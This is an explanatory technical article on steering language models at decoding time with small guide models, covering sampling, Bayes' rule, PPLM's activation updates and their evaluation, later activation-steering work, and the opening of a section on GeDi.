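# Steering large language models with small attribute models during decoding, and when the small model takes over

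## How can a large language model be steered while it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and a program then draws one. A second, much smaller model can change those probabilities before the draw, pushing the text toward a chosen topic, a positive tone or polite language without retraining the large model. The large model is the base model, and the small one is the guide. The most common guide is an attribute model, which estimates how likely a text is to have a wanted property, or attribute. Researchers published the three founding methods, PPLM, GeDi and FUDGE, between 2019 and 2021, and later work used reward models and small tuned language models as guides.

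### How a model picks the next token

The pieces are called tokens: words or parts of words, tens of thousands of them in a typical vocabulary. The model reads the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, and computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils, and only three tokens can come next in the reply: "100", "a" and "wonderfully". At T = 1, logits of 5.0, 2.58 and 1.19 give them probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "100" to 0.99, while raising T to 2 flattens the distribution and lowers it to 0.69. The program draws a token, adds it to the prefix and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the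 token probabilities at each step: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · … · p(xₙ|x₁…xₙ₋₁).

For questions of fact, always taking the most likely token, known as greedy decoding, works better than drawing tokens at random. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the capital of Australia. A good model puts most of its probability on Canberra but some on Melbourne and Sydney, so random sampling will occasionally pick one of those. Random sampling is useful for longer passages, where greedy decoding often gets stuck repeating a phrase. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports a test in which GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter model from OpenAI, continued the openings of 5,000 web documents. Under greedy decoding, 73.66 percent of the continuations got stuck in this way.

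Plain sampling has the opposite problem. Softmax never outputs a zero, so even absurd continuations keep some probability, as *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out. Each is unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and their combined probability is high enough that sampling occasionally picks one. That token then becomes part of the prefix and skews the predictions for later tokens.

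The usual remedy is to cut off this tail. Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining ones to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold p, such as 0.95. In the boiling-point example, a threshold of 0.95 keeps "100" and "a" and drops "wonderfully". Unlike a fixed k, the nucleus grows where many words would fit and shrinks where only one or two would. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why such cuts work. Discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero probability under the true distribution of text, which the model only approximates.

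Temperature and cut-offs change what a model writes without changing its weights, but they apply regardless of content. A guide intervenes at the same point to steer the text toward desired qualities.

### Bayes' rule, for a whole text and for one token

Here a is the attribute, such as a positive tone, and p(x) is the probability the base model gives to a text x. The aim is to sample from p(x|a), the probability of x among texts that have the attribute. This is more demanding than writing something positive. If the base model rates one text as ten times more likely than another, equally positive one, p(x|a) keeps that ratio. Everything the base model has learned about which texts are sensible, grammatical or true should carry over, except where it bears on tone.

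Bayes' rule gives the missing distribution:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator p(a) is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result, and the rule shortens to p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x). The new term, p(a|x), is a classifier that takes a text and returns the probability that the text is positive. Such classifiers can be small. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the developers' account of PPLM, explains that recognising positive text is easier than writing it. For PPLM, a single layer of about 4,000 parameters, applied to the base model's internal representations, was enough.

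Nobody can list all possible texts and multiply through, so the rule has to work one token at a time. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, write the step as follows, here with the prefix spelled out:

p(token | prefix, a) ∝ p(token | prefix) · p(a | prefix + token)

The scaling constant here is p(a | prefix), the chance of a positive text before the new token is added. When the steps of a text are multiplied together, each step's attribute score cancels against the next step's constant, leaving only p(a|x)/p(a). The token-by-token procedure therefore samples from the same p(x|a) as the rule for whole texts. This holds only if the attribute score is correct for unfinished texts, meaning that it gives the probability that the text will be positive once the base model has finished writing it. A classifier trained on complete reviews won't necessarily give that probability.

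Now let a positive-tone attribute model score the three candidate tokens.

| Next token | Base model | Attribute model | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "100" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.360 | 0.86 |
| "a" | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.10 |
| "wonderfully" | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.05 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.419, gives the last column, whose entries add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The right answer, "100", is still clearly the most likely. "Wonderfully" has more than doubled its probability, but it started 45 times less likely than "100". Its attribute score is 2.4 times as high, which still leaves it about 19 times less likely. Halving all three attribute scores would not change these probabilities, because only the ratios between the scores matter here.

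With logits, the program does the same step by adding the logarithm of each token's attribute score to that token's logit, then applying softmax as usual. Bayes' rule gives this logarithm a weight of 1. Many methods multiply it by a larger number, the steering strength ω, which is the same as raising the score to the power ω. In the example, this makes "wonderfully" more likely.

### What else was on offer in 2019

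Prompting required no extra training, but GPT-2 had not been trained to follow instructions. Keskar and colleagues described prompts as only a rough guide or starting point for the text.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on texts that have the attribute, gave firmer control but required a new model for each attribute. It also changes more than the attribute, since a model tuned on glowing film reviews learns both to be positive and to write about films. Yang and Klein note that these two effects are hard to separate. Uber also warned of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a small dataset damages abilities the model already had.

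Keskar and colleagues, at Salesforce Research, trained a model called CTRL from scratch to represent p(x|c) directly, where c is a control code placed in front of each training text. Given the opening "A knife", the horror code produces text about a scream and a spider, while the reviews code produces a satisfied customer and a rating of 4.0. The results were good, but CTRL has 1.63 billion parameters, and training it took 140 gigabytes of text and about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised TPU hardware. A user who wants an attribute that the codes do not cover has to train again. Uber put the cost of training one large model at $61,000.

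The remaining option is to leave the base model unchanged, generate many texts and keep one that fits. The strict form, rejection sampling, generates a text, checks it for the attribute and tries again if it fails. With a perfect check, this samples exactly from p(x|a), but it needs 1/p(a) attempts on average. That is practical for an attribute found in one text out of five, but not for one found in one out of a million. The looser form generates a fixed number of texts and picks the highest-scoring one, so the result can be no better than the best text in the list. Li, Galley and colleagues reranked lists of chatbot replies in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* and observed that the method depends heavily on the list being varied enough.

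*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced PPLM, tested picking the best of several samples as a baseline on a 345-million-parameter GPT-2. For seven topics, such as space or religion, human raters found 11.1 percent of single samples on topic and 15.8 percent of the picked ones. For positive or negative sentiment, picking raised the share with the intended sentiment from 19.3 to 41.5 percent. Dathathri and colleagues attribute the difference to the base rate, since an unsteered model writes negative sentences fairly often and a handful of samples will usually contain one. That is probably only part of the explanation. If every prompt had the same 11.1 percent chance of producing an on-topic text, a perfect judge choosing between two independent texts would reach 21 percent, so either the topic scorer was weak or some topics hardly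 ever came up.

Multiplying the base model's probabilities by those of an attribute model promised to avoid all of these drawbacks. This method doesn't require retraining the base model or generating and discarding many texts, and users can swap one attribute model for another. Uber compared the arrangement to a mouse sitting on a woolly mammoth and telling it where to go.

### Where the idea came from

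The phrase "plug and play" comes from image generation. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) paired a network that can generate many kinds of images with a separate, replaceable classifier that controls what it generates. They start from the same product, p(x) · p(y|x), where y is the class of the image. They describe it as a "product of experts", in which each factor imposes a soft constraint. The factor p(x) is higher for more realistic images, and p(y|x) is higher for images that better match the chosen class, such as a piano. The method starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts it slightly to raise both factors, adding a little random noise for variety.

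Without the p(x) factor, the procedure tends to produce "fooling" images, which no person would recognise but which the classifier assigns to the wanted class with high confidence. Similarly, Uber reports that optimising text for positivity alone can yield strings such as "great great great great great". Nguyen and colleagues also gave the two factors separate multipliers, because this worked better in practice than the equal weights that follow from Bayes' rule. The steering strength was therefore an empirical adjustment from the start.

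Researchers in text generation had meanwhile arrived at something similar, called weighted decoding. Hafez, an interactive poetry system that Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, describe, scores each candidate word w by

log p(w) + Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(w)

where each fᵢ is a simple feature of the word (its sentiment in a dictionary, its length, whether it alliterates with the word before) and each wᵢ is a weight, most of which users set with a slider. Words that the user asks for get a weight of 5, which amounts to multiplying their probability by e⁵, or about 148. Moving the sliders for sentiment and alliteration turned "A lonely part of you and me tonight" into "A lovely dream of you and me tonight". In 71 percent of test sessions, users rated at least one adjusted poem above the default.

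Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, replaced the hand-made features with trained models. Four small networks scored a draft for repetition, contradiction, relevance and word choice, and the decoder added their weighted scores to the language model's log-probability. When the scores are log-probabilities, the sum is again a product of experts. Most of the scorers were trained on partial texts because they have to score unfinished drafts during decoding. On fiction, raters preferred the guided output to the language model's unguided output by 47 to 32 percent.

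*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) exposed the weak point of weighted decoding, which it used to make a chatbot's replies less generic by rewarding rare words. When a user mentions studying law, the bot replies "That sounds like a lot of fun!" at weight 0, and at weight 3 it adds a question about how long the user has been studying. At weight 7 the reply is "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at weight 10 it is fragments of several languages. The weight at which replies stopped making sense differed between examples, so no single setting was safe. In the same example, a chatbot trained with control variables, much as CTRL was, gave sensible replies across its whole range, but the range was narrow, and for some attributes the chatbot never learned to follow the control. See and colleagues concluded that learned control is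 safer, because too strong a weight during decoding can push the text outside the distribution the model learned.

Some of this trouble comes from the features. A word's rarity is not a probability that the finished text will have an attribute, so there is no reason to expect the sum to equal p(x|a) at any weight. Dathathri and colleagues also used weighted decoding as a baseline for their own method, PPLM, which changes the base model's internal activations instead of reweighting its output. Raters found 35.7 percent of the weighted decoding texts on topic, well above unsteered GPT-2, but only 18.9 percent matched the wanted sentiment, about the same as unsteered GPT-2 in a separate round of ratings.

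### What the usual measures miss

Work on steering reports much the same few numbers from paper to paper, and each can mislead.

Attribute accuracy is the share of texts that have the desired property, as judged by human raters or by a classifier other than the guide. These two measures can differ greatly. In Dathathri and colleagues' sentiment test, one baseline was a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positivity. An external classifier judged that 77.8 percent of its texts had the right sentiment, while human raters, who compared them side by side with PPLM's, judged that 13.3 percent did.

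Perplexity is a proxy for fluency. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some language model, usually a different one from the model under test. A perplexity of 10 means that the text was as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text only up to a point, because repetitive text is also easy to predict. In the GPT-2 experiments that introduced nucleus sampling, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while greedy decoding produced endlessly repeating text with a perplexity of 1.50. Unusual writing can have a high perplexity even when it is good. When Yang and Klein tested systems that complete rhyming couplets, Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 333.8, compared with 44.3 for plain GPT-2's output.

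Papers measure repetition with distinct n-grams, a score from Li and colleagues that divides the number of different words, or different word pairs, by the total number of words generated. Gibberish also scores very high. The positivity-tuned GPT-2 had the most varied vocabulary in its comparison but by far the worst perplexity, 217.3. The score also rises when there are fewer samples, so comparing scores across papers is risky.

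Human fluency ratings, typically on a scale from 1 to 5, avoid the worst of these errors. But a rater who judges one passage at a time cannot notice that a system writes nearly the same passage every time. For this reason, the nucleus-sampling study by Holtzman and colleagues combined human judgements with a statistical test of variety.

None of the four measures checks whether a text is correct. This hardly mattered in the early experiments, because the prompts were openings such as "The potato" or "The country", which have no wrong continuation. The boiling-point question does have a correct answer. A reply that begins with "wonderfully" and never gives a temperature could still be rated positive, fluent and varied, even though the base model could have given the answer. Because the guide is thousands of times smaller than the model it steers, it matters a great deal whether it directs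 the large model's knowledge and skill toward a chosen end or replaces the large model in determining the content.

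## How does PPLM steer a model through its activations?

PPLM steers by changing the base model's activations, the numbers the network computes between the prefix and the logits. The model's unchanged layers then turn the altered activations into new probabilities. A short list of scientific words can also raise the probability of scientific words not on the list, because the change passes through what the base model has learned about which words belong together.

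### One step, in order

GPT-2 is a transformer, as are nearly all later language models. For every token in the prefix, each layer of a transformer computes two vectors (ordered lists of numbers), a key and a value. When the model processes the newest token, each layer compares it with the keys of all earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more that token's value contributes to the result. Programs cache the keys and values to avoid reprocessing the whole prefix for every new token. Dathathri and colleagues call this cache the history, H. They chose to modify it because earlier tokens influence later predictions only through it.

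PPLM produces one token as follows:

1. The base model processes the newest token together with H and outputs probabilities for the next one. This is a forward pass.
2. The attribute model computes log p(a|x), its score for how well the text fits the attribute.
3. The program works back through the base model's layers to find the gradient of that score with respect to H, meaning how much a tiny increase in each cached number would raise the score.
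4. The program adds a small shift, ΔH, in the direction of the gradient, then repeats the first three steps with the shifted cache. It makes 3 to 10 such updates per token.
5. A last forward pass with H + ΔH gives the modified probabilities.
6. The program mixes these with the unmodified probabilities and draws a token from the ten likeliest.

The update in the fourth step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ

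where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH), ‖g‖ is its length and ΔH starts at zero. With γ = 1, dividing by the length leaves only the direction, and each update moves a layer's cache by exactly the step size α. This α is PPLM's steering strength, and at zero the base model writes as usual. For most topics Dathathri and colleagues made three updates with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and for sentiment ten updates with α = 0.03 and γ = 1.

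PPLM shifts the model's stored representations of the prefix without changing the model's weights or the words of the prefix. If the prefix is "The potato" and the topic is science, the representations of those two words shift toward ones that make scientific words more likely to follow. Dathathri and colleagues describe the shifts as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

PPLM still targets p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x), but only approximates it. It omits the random noise that Nguyen and colleagues added to each adjustment in their work on images, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. It also takes a few gradient steps to raise the attribute score instead of multiplying each token's probability by that score, so no value of α guarantees the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

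### The two attribute models

The simpler attribute model is a bag of words, a plain list of terms for a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words as the next token:

log p(a|x) = log (p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ))

PPLM's bag-of-words attribute model is a list of topic words and has no trained parameters. The science list runs from "astronomy" to "weigh", and the military list from "academy" to "wound". In one text steered toward science, the unlisted words "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first listed word, "laws".

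A passage needs a topic word only now and then. When steering with a word list, PPLM therefore divides the gradient by the largest gradient length so far instead of the current one, which keeps the update small when no listed word is close to fitting. It also alters the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens, because Dathathri and colleagues found that this made the text more fluent.

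PPLM uses a classifier for attributes such as sentiment, which are hard to capture in a list of words. The classifier averages the base model's final-layer activations over the text and applies a single linear layer. This layer has about 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the base model. The sentiment classifier was trained on sentences from film reviews.

This classifier has to score a text that includes the next token, which the program has not yet drawn. PPLM therefore feeds the base model a blend of all possible next tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and scores the result. This lets the gradient flow back to the cache, though Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. The estimate also covers only one token ahead, which is a handicap when the goal lies several words away, and PPLM did badly on rhyming couplets when Yang and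 Klein later tested it.

### Why unchecked updates end in nonsense

The classifier was trained on activations from real sentences. Its gradient points toward a higher score, whether or not any sensible text lies in that direction. Because the classifier is linear, its score keeps rising as the activations move further in the same direction, and it will assign a probability near 1 to activations that no normal sentence would produce. Such activations are the text equivalent of the "fooling" images from the earlier work on pictures.

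The failure is easier to see with a word list, because a model that writes only listed words gets the highest possible score. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" toward science at nine strengths. At α = 0.01 the text cites researchers at Johns Hopkins, and at 0.03 a team at a Max Planck institute. At 0.05 there is one sensible sentence, followed by "experiment" repeated to the end, and at 0.1 the repetition starts within the first sentence. Some of the fluent text is also false, such as the claim at 0.01 that potatoes grow on genetically engineered wheat and corn. But the text already places the potato in the carrot family at 0.0001, where the steering is almost off, so steering doesn't explain every error.

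PPLM has two main safeguards. The first is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the modified probabilities have moved from the unmodified ones. The program subtracts 0.01 times this divergence from the attribute score before it takes the gradient, which discourages updates that distort the output heavily.

The second safeguard is the mixing in the sixth step. If p is the unmodified distribution and p̃ the modified one, the program draws from

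p̃ʷ · p¹⁻ʷ, rescaled to sum to 1

with a weight w between 0.8 and 0.95. This is a weighted geometric mean. Suppose that, in the boiling-point example, the updates have moved "100" from 0.90 to 0.20, "a" from 0.08 to 0.10 and "wonderfully" from 0.02 to 0.70. With w = 0.9, the mix gives 0.28, 0.12 and 0.60. The right answer recovers a little, but "wonderfully" is still the likeliest token.

The mixing therefore keeps the output only loosely tied to the base model. If the base model rates one token a million times less likely than another, and the updates make the two equally likely, the mix leaves the first only about four times less likely, because it raises the base model's ratio to the power 0.1. Much of PPLM's fluency must come from the small steps and from using the base model itself to compute p̃. When those failed, Dathathri and colleagues could turn to cruder remedies, either stopping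 the updates after 20 tokens, which kept one "potato chip experiment" text from collapsing into repetition, or discarding texts whose share of distinct word sequences was too low.

### What human raters found

The main experiments tested the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on its own, with reranking, with gradient updates, and with both. Reranking means generating ten texts and keeping those that the attribute model scores highest. The topic tests paired seven word lists with 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary", and produced three texts per pairing, or 420 per method. The sentiment tests used 15 openings, such as "The chicken", and produced 45 texts for each of the two sentiments. Nine outside annotators compared texts in pairs without knowing which method had produced them. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. The annotators also rated each text's fluency from 1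 to 5.

| Method | On topic (%) | Fluency, topics | Right sentiment (%) | Fluency, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 11.1 | 3.60 | 19.3 | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8 | 3.68 | 41.5 | 3.65 |
| Gradients only | 46.9 | 3.39 | 39.6 | 2.79 |
| Gradients and reranking | 51.7 | 3.52 | 73.7 | 3.29 |

For topics, the gradients produced nearly all of the improvement and reduced fluency only slightly. For sentiment, gradients alone did slightly worse than reranking alone and lowered fluency by three quarters of a point. Perplexity did not reflect this drop, at 42.1 for GPT-2 alone and 41.8 with gradients. The high sentiment figure of 73.7 percent depends on generating ten steered texts and keeping only one. Dathathri and colleagues selected less strictly for topics, keeping the best three of every ten.

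The sentiment average also combines two very different results. Gradients alone raised the share of texts that raters found positive from 3.7 to 41.5 percent, but raised the share they found negative only from 34.8 to 37.8 percent, while reranking alone raised the negative share to 54.8 percent. With a clickbait classifier, the share of clickbait texts fell from 36.3 to 33.3 percent with gradients alone and rose to 60.7 percent only when reranking was added. Gradient steering helped most where the base model rarely produced the attribute by itself, which is also where reranking has the fewest suitable texts to choose from.

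Results also varied widely by topic. With both techniques, 69.4 percent of politics texts matched their topic, compared with 27.2 percent of military texts. On the military and legal topics, PPLM did worse than the weighted-decoding baseline, which made every listed word 11 times as likely before rescaling. For legal texts, the baseline reached 63.3 percent and PPLM 40.6 percent, though raters judged the two methods' texts in separate comparisons.

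These gaps matter because a text's rating depends on what it is compared with. Full PPLM scored 73.7 percent on sentiment when raters compared it with its own variants, but 61.1 percent when they compared it with weighted decoding. In the comparison with CTRL, PPLM scored 56.0 percent to CTRL's 50.0 on the five topics that CTRL's codes cover, and 70.0 to CTRL's 76.7 on sentiment. That is a good result for a model less than a quarter of CTRL's size with a word list or a one-layer classifier attached.

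Dathathri and colleagues also tried prompts that clash with the attribute, doubling or tripling α for them. When steered toward positivity, the continuation of "The food is awful" becomes a rave review of a rock musical after a few words. When steered toward space, the continuation of "The pizza" describes a restaurant with room for "space spaces" and ends by repeating the word. Both texts have the intended attribute, but they lose the original subject or stop making sense.

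### Less toxic text, mostly under attack

To make GPT-2 less toxic, Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on a public collection of toxic comments and moved GPT-2's cached activations against the classifier's gradient. They used two kinds of prompt, and four volunteers labelled the results.

The first sort consisted of adversarial triggers, meaningless strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text. Across ten triggers, PPLM reduced the number of toxic texts from 318 to 23 out of 500. However, the only comparison was with unmodified GPT-2. Such narrowly optimised strings may stop working when anything disturbs the activations, so a comparison with a random shift of the same size would have shown how much of the drop was due to the classifier.

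The second kind of prompt was an ordinary single word, with 50 texts generated for each word before steering and 50 after. The number of toxic texts fell from 5 to 3 for "Asians" and from 6 to 2 for "Jews", but rose from 4 to 5 for "Blacks". None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the experiment does not show whether PPLM reduces toxicity in everyday use. Following the gradient in the opposite direction can also make text more toxic, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge.

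### Minutes per token

PPLM makes several updates per token, and each update requires a forward and a backward pass through the base model. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations, and measured 148.5 seconds per token on a single graphics card. This is too slow for live conversation, and PPLM's slowness was one of the reasons for developing GeDi, which avoids the backward passes.

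Madotto and colleagues found another way to save time. They used PPLM to generate a set of replies with each attribute, then used these to train adapters, small modules inserted into each layer of the otherwise unchanged model. An adapter adds less than 1.5 percent to the model's parameters and takes 0.123 seconds per token. Raters also found the adapters' replies more consistent with the attribute than PPLM's. However, each attribute required a new round of training, which plug-and-play methods were meant to avoid, and the replies had a narrower vocabulary, with negative ones repeatedly using "horrible", "terrible" and "worst".

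In their tests, which had both safeguards switched on, PPLM's replies satisfied its own attribute models 73 percent of the time, but separately trained classifiers found the attribute in only 50 percent. Some of this gap probably comes from differences in training data, since the outside sentiment classifier had learned from Amazon reviews. But one would also expect such a gap if some updates fool the attribute model, raising its score without changing the text in a way that another judge would recognise.

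### A second look in 2022

Two years after PPLM appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the conference's Blog Track post *PPLM Revisited* reran the original code with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list. With the settings unchanged, only one of three texts contained a military word, in a context closer to cooking. After tuning along the lines PPLM's developers recommend, all three texts contained military words but had no real connection to potatoes. The example in the original paper had far more military content than any of these.

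The re-examination then tried 400 random combinations of four settings: the step size, the weight of the KL penalty, the mixing weight and the number of tokens after which the updates stop. Each combination was used to generate five short texts for each of 31 pairings of prompt and word list. Higher values of all four settings were associated with lower perplexity, while lower step sizes and mixing weights were associated with more varied wording. Stronger steering probably lowers perplexity because it makes the text repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict. Tuning PPLM for low perplexity alone may therefore lead to the "experiment experiment" failure.

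Another problem is that the word-list formula favors words that are already likely. The score is the logarithm of a sum, so the gradient weights each word by its share of the list's total probability. If "sport" has a probability of 0.001 and three technical terms have 0.00001 each, "sport" gets 97 percent of the weight. The ICLR Blog Track post tested this with the words "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the texts were about sport. Giving the rarer words larger weights inside the sum moved the texts closer to technical subjects, though not reliably.

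For specialised topics, the prompt mattered more than the word list. With no prompt and a list of 50 terms from a machine-learning glossary, PPLM wrote vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning. GPT-2 stayed on the subject by itself, with no list, when given the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset", which names a standard practice dataset. Similarly, a list of question words produced no questions, but PPLM did write questions when the text started with "What" and the list contained only a question mark. These are small tests, judged by eye from good and bad examples, and an empty prompt is about the hardest case for steering. Still, they suggest that PPLM works best when the base model is already close to the topic.

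The last test used a list of the most common English words to try to make the text simpler. The share of words that were among the 1,000 most common rose from 61 to 79 percent, but readability barely changed. One standard index improved from 69 to 70.8, while another worsened from 10.6 to 11.7. At a high step size, PPLM also made GPT-2 begin sentences with lower-case letters, because the list contained only lower-case words and overrode the model's ability to capitalise correctly.

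### From PPLM to activation steering

Later researchers also changed activations and left the weights alone, but looked for directions that worked better and took less computation to find. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, call PPLM "an early antecedent" of this work. Their method needs no classifier or gradients, only forward passes and a suitable pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They run the base model on both prompts and subtract the second set of activations at a chosen layer from the first to get a steering vector. They multiply this vector by a strength, typically between 3 and 15, and add it to the activations at that layer when the model processes the user's prompt. With this vector, GPT-2's continuation of "I hate you because" changes from an insult to a declaration of love. One limitation is that the vector stays the same whatever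 the user writes.

Other work kept PPLM's gradient and replaced its classifier. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong et al., 2024) introduced RE-Control, which trains a value function on the base model's activations to estimate the score that the finished text will receive. PPLM's classifier, by contrast, scores the text only up to the next token. During generation, RE-Control uses gradient ascent to find a vector that raises the estimate, and adds it to the activations just before the output layer. This avoids a backward pass through the whole base model, but training takes much more work. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) reports that Kong et al. used 349,000 prompts to collect the training data. The value function is also much larger than PPLM's classifier. In *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which copies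 RE-Control's value function, the two main layers alone have about 34 million parameters, compared with about 1,000 per attribute in PPLM.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, went back to classifiers, this time to steer toward several attributes at once. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small network with two hidden layers to recognise all the attributes from the activations at a single layer. During generation it changes those activations, a, by

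a′ = a − α · ∇L

where L is the classifier's average raw score for the attributes to avoid minus its average for the wanted ones. The gradient runs only through the small classifier, and in the basic version one update is enough.

The hidden layers let the steering direction vary with the text. A linear classifier has the form w·x + b, and its gradient with respect to the activations x is w for every text. Applied directly to the activations, this gradient would amount to a fixed steering vector. PPLM's linear classifier could still produce varying directions because its gradient also passed back through the base model. *WAQS* (2026) contrasts the linear form with a classifier that adds a quadratic term, xᵀWx. Its gradient is 2Wx + w, so the steering direction changes with the activations at every token.

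Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, using six conversational tones and ten debating styles. They measured success with a separate classifier on the final layer. For a single tone, K-Steering raised the probability of the target by 0.17 to 0.46, depending on the model, while fixed vectors averaged from contrasting examples raised it by 0.11 to 0.24. With three tones at once, the gains fell to between 0.07 and 0.09 for K-Steering and to 0.04 or less for fixed vectors. For pairs of tones, fixed vectors did better on one of the models. A language model that judged the texts themselves agreed with the classifier about the better method in 10 of 15 cases, even though Oozeer and colleagues had picked the cases with the widest gaps.

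K-Steering drops PPLM's KL penalty and its mixing step. Instead, Oozeer and colleagues searched for the largest α at which another language model still rated the text as coherent. Beyond a certain strength, repeated updates made the text incoherent, as in PPLM. The researchers also tested general knowledge with 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Under K-Steering, two of the models kept exactly their unsteered averages, 57.9 and 57.3 percent, while fixed vectors lowered the second to between 52.8 and 55.5. The identical scores suggest that K-Steering hardly affected the choice of answer. Multiple-choice answers cannot show whether a model's knowledge survives in a long reply with a strongly steered tone.

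A later paper, *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses a different form of the KL penalty. Its method searches for steering vectors that raise a reward model's score for a particular prompt. Two vectors of the same length can have very different effects on the output, so the method penalises each vector according to how much it changes the token probabilities, using an approximation to KL divergence. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty cut the measured divergence from 162.2 to 47.5, and the average reward was 9.60 with it and 9.31 without. Rewards varied from prompt to prompt by far more than this difference, and the same reward model both steered and graded the texts, but there was no sign that staying closer to the base model reduced the reward. Penalising KL divergence directly, which is closer to what PPLM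 does, gave a reward of 8.49, below the 8.89 from picking the best of 256 unsteered texts.

All the gradient-based methods rest on the assumption that a direction which helps a classifier recognise a property will also help the base model produce it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this failed. The experiments used models that pass their activations through the same layers several times, and a classifier that predicted from those activations whether an answer would be correct. They covered seven ways of turning such signals into a steering direction, including the gradient of a classifier's score. The outputs changed, but not in the intended way. The tests were small, and correctness is harder to add to a text than a cheerful tone or a few words about science.

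## How does GeDi score every possible next token at once?

The token-by-token form of Bayes' rule requires an attribute score for every possible next token. An ordinary classifier returns one score per text, so it would have to run on the prefix plus "100", then the prefix plus "a", and so on through GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A 100-token reply would take about five million runs. PPLM avoids those runs by using gradients, but its backward passes are slow. Yang and Klein cut the number of runs by scoring only the base model's 200 most probable tokens. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, many token-level guides are still slow because they need one query per candidate.

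GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", scores the whole vocabulary with two runs of a small language model. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *GeDi*. Their team included Keskar and McCann, who had built CTRL, and GeDi's small model resembles a small CTRL used only to score tokens.

### One small model, two labels

The guide is a class-conditional language model. It reads a label, such as "positive" or "negative", followed by the prefix, and like any language model it outputs a probability for every possible next token. GeDi uses it as follows:

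1. The guide reads the prefix behind the wanted label, c, and outputs a probability for each next token x.
2. The guide does the same behind the unwanted label, c̄.
3. For each label, the program multiplies these probabilities by the probability of the prefix under that label, which it has kept from earlier steps. This gives P(prefix + x | c) and P(prefix + x | c̄).
4. Bayes' rule turns each pair of numbers into an attribute score.
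5. The program combines the scores with the base model's probabilities and picks a token.

If both labels are equally common, the rule in the fourth step is

p(c | prefix + x) = P(prefix + x | c) / [P(prefix + x | c) + P(prefix + x | c̄)]

In the boiling-point example, suppose that the prefix is equally likely under both labels and that the guide gives the three candidates these probabilities:

| Next token | With "positive" | With "negative" | Attribute score |
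|---|---|---|---|
| "100" | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| "a" | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| "wonderfully" | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

The guide gives "a" a higher probability than "wonderfully" under either label, but the score depends only on the ratio between the two columns. The scores are the same as the imaginary classifier's earlier, so multiplying them by the base model's probabilities again leaves "100" at 0.86. Unlike the classifier, the guide could score 50,000 candidates in the same number of runs as three.

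In the speed test, the guide had 345 million parameters and the base model, GPT-2 XL, had 1.5 billion. Krause and colleagues measured 0.060 seconds per token for GPT-2 XL alone, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM. GeDi therefore added 58 percent to the base model's time, about what one would expect from running the guide twice per token when it is less than a quarter of the base model's size. PPLM took 33 times as long as GeDi. The time GeDi adds depends on the guide, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the base model grows.

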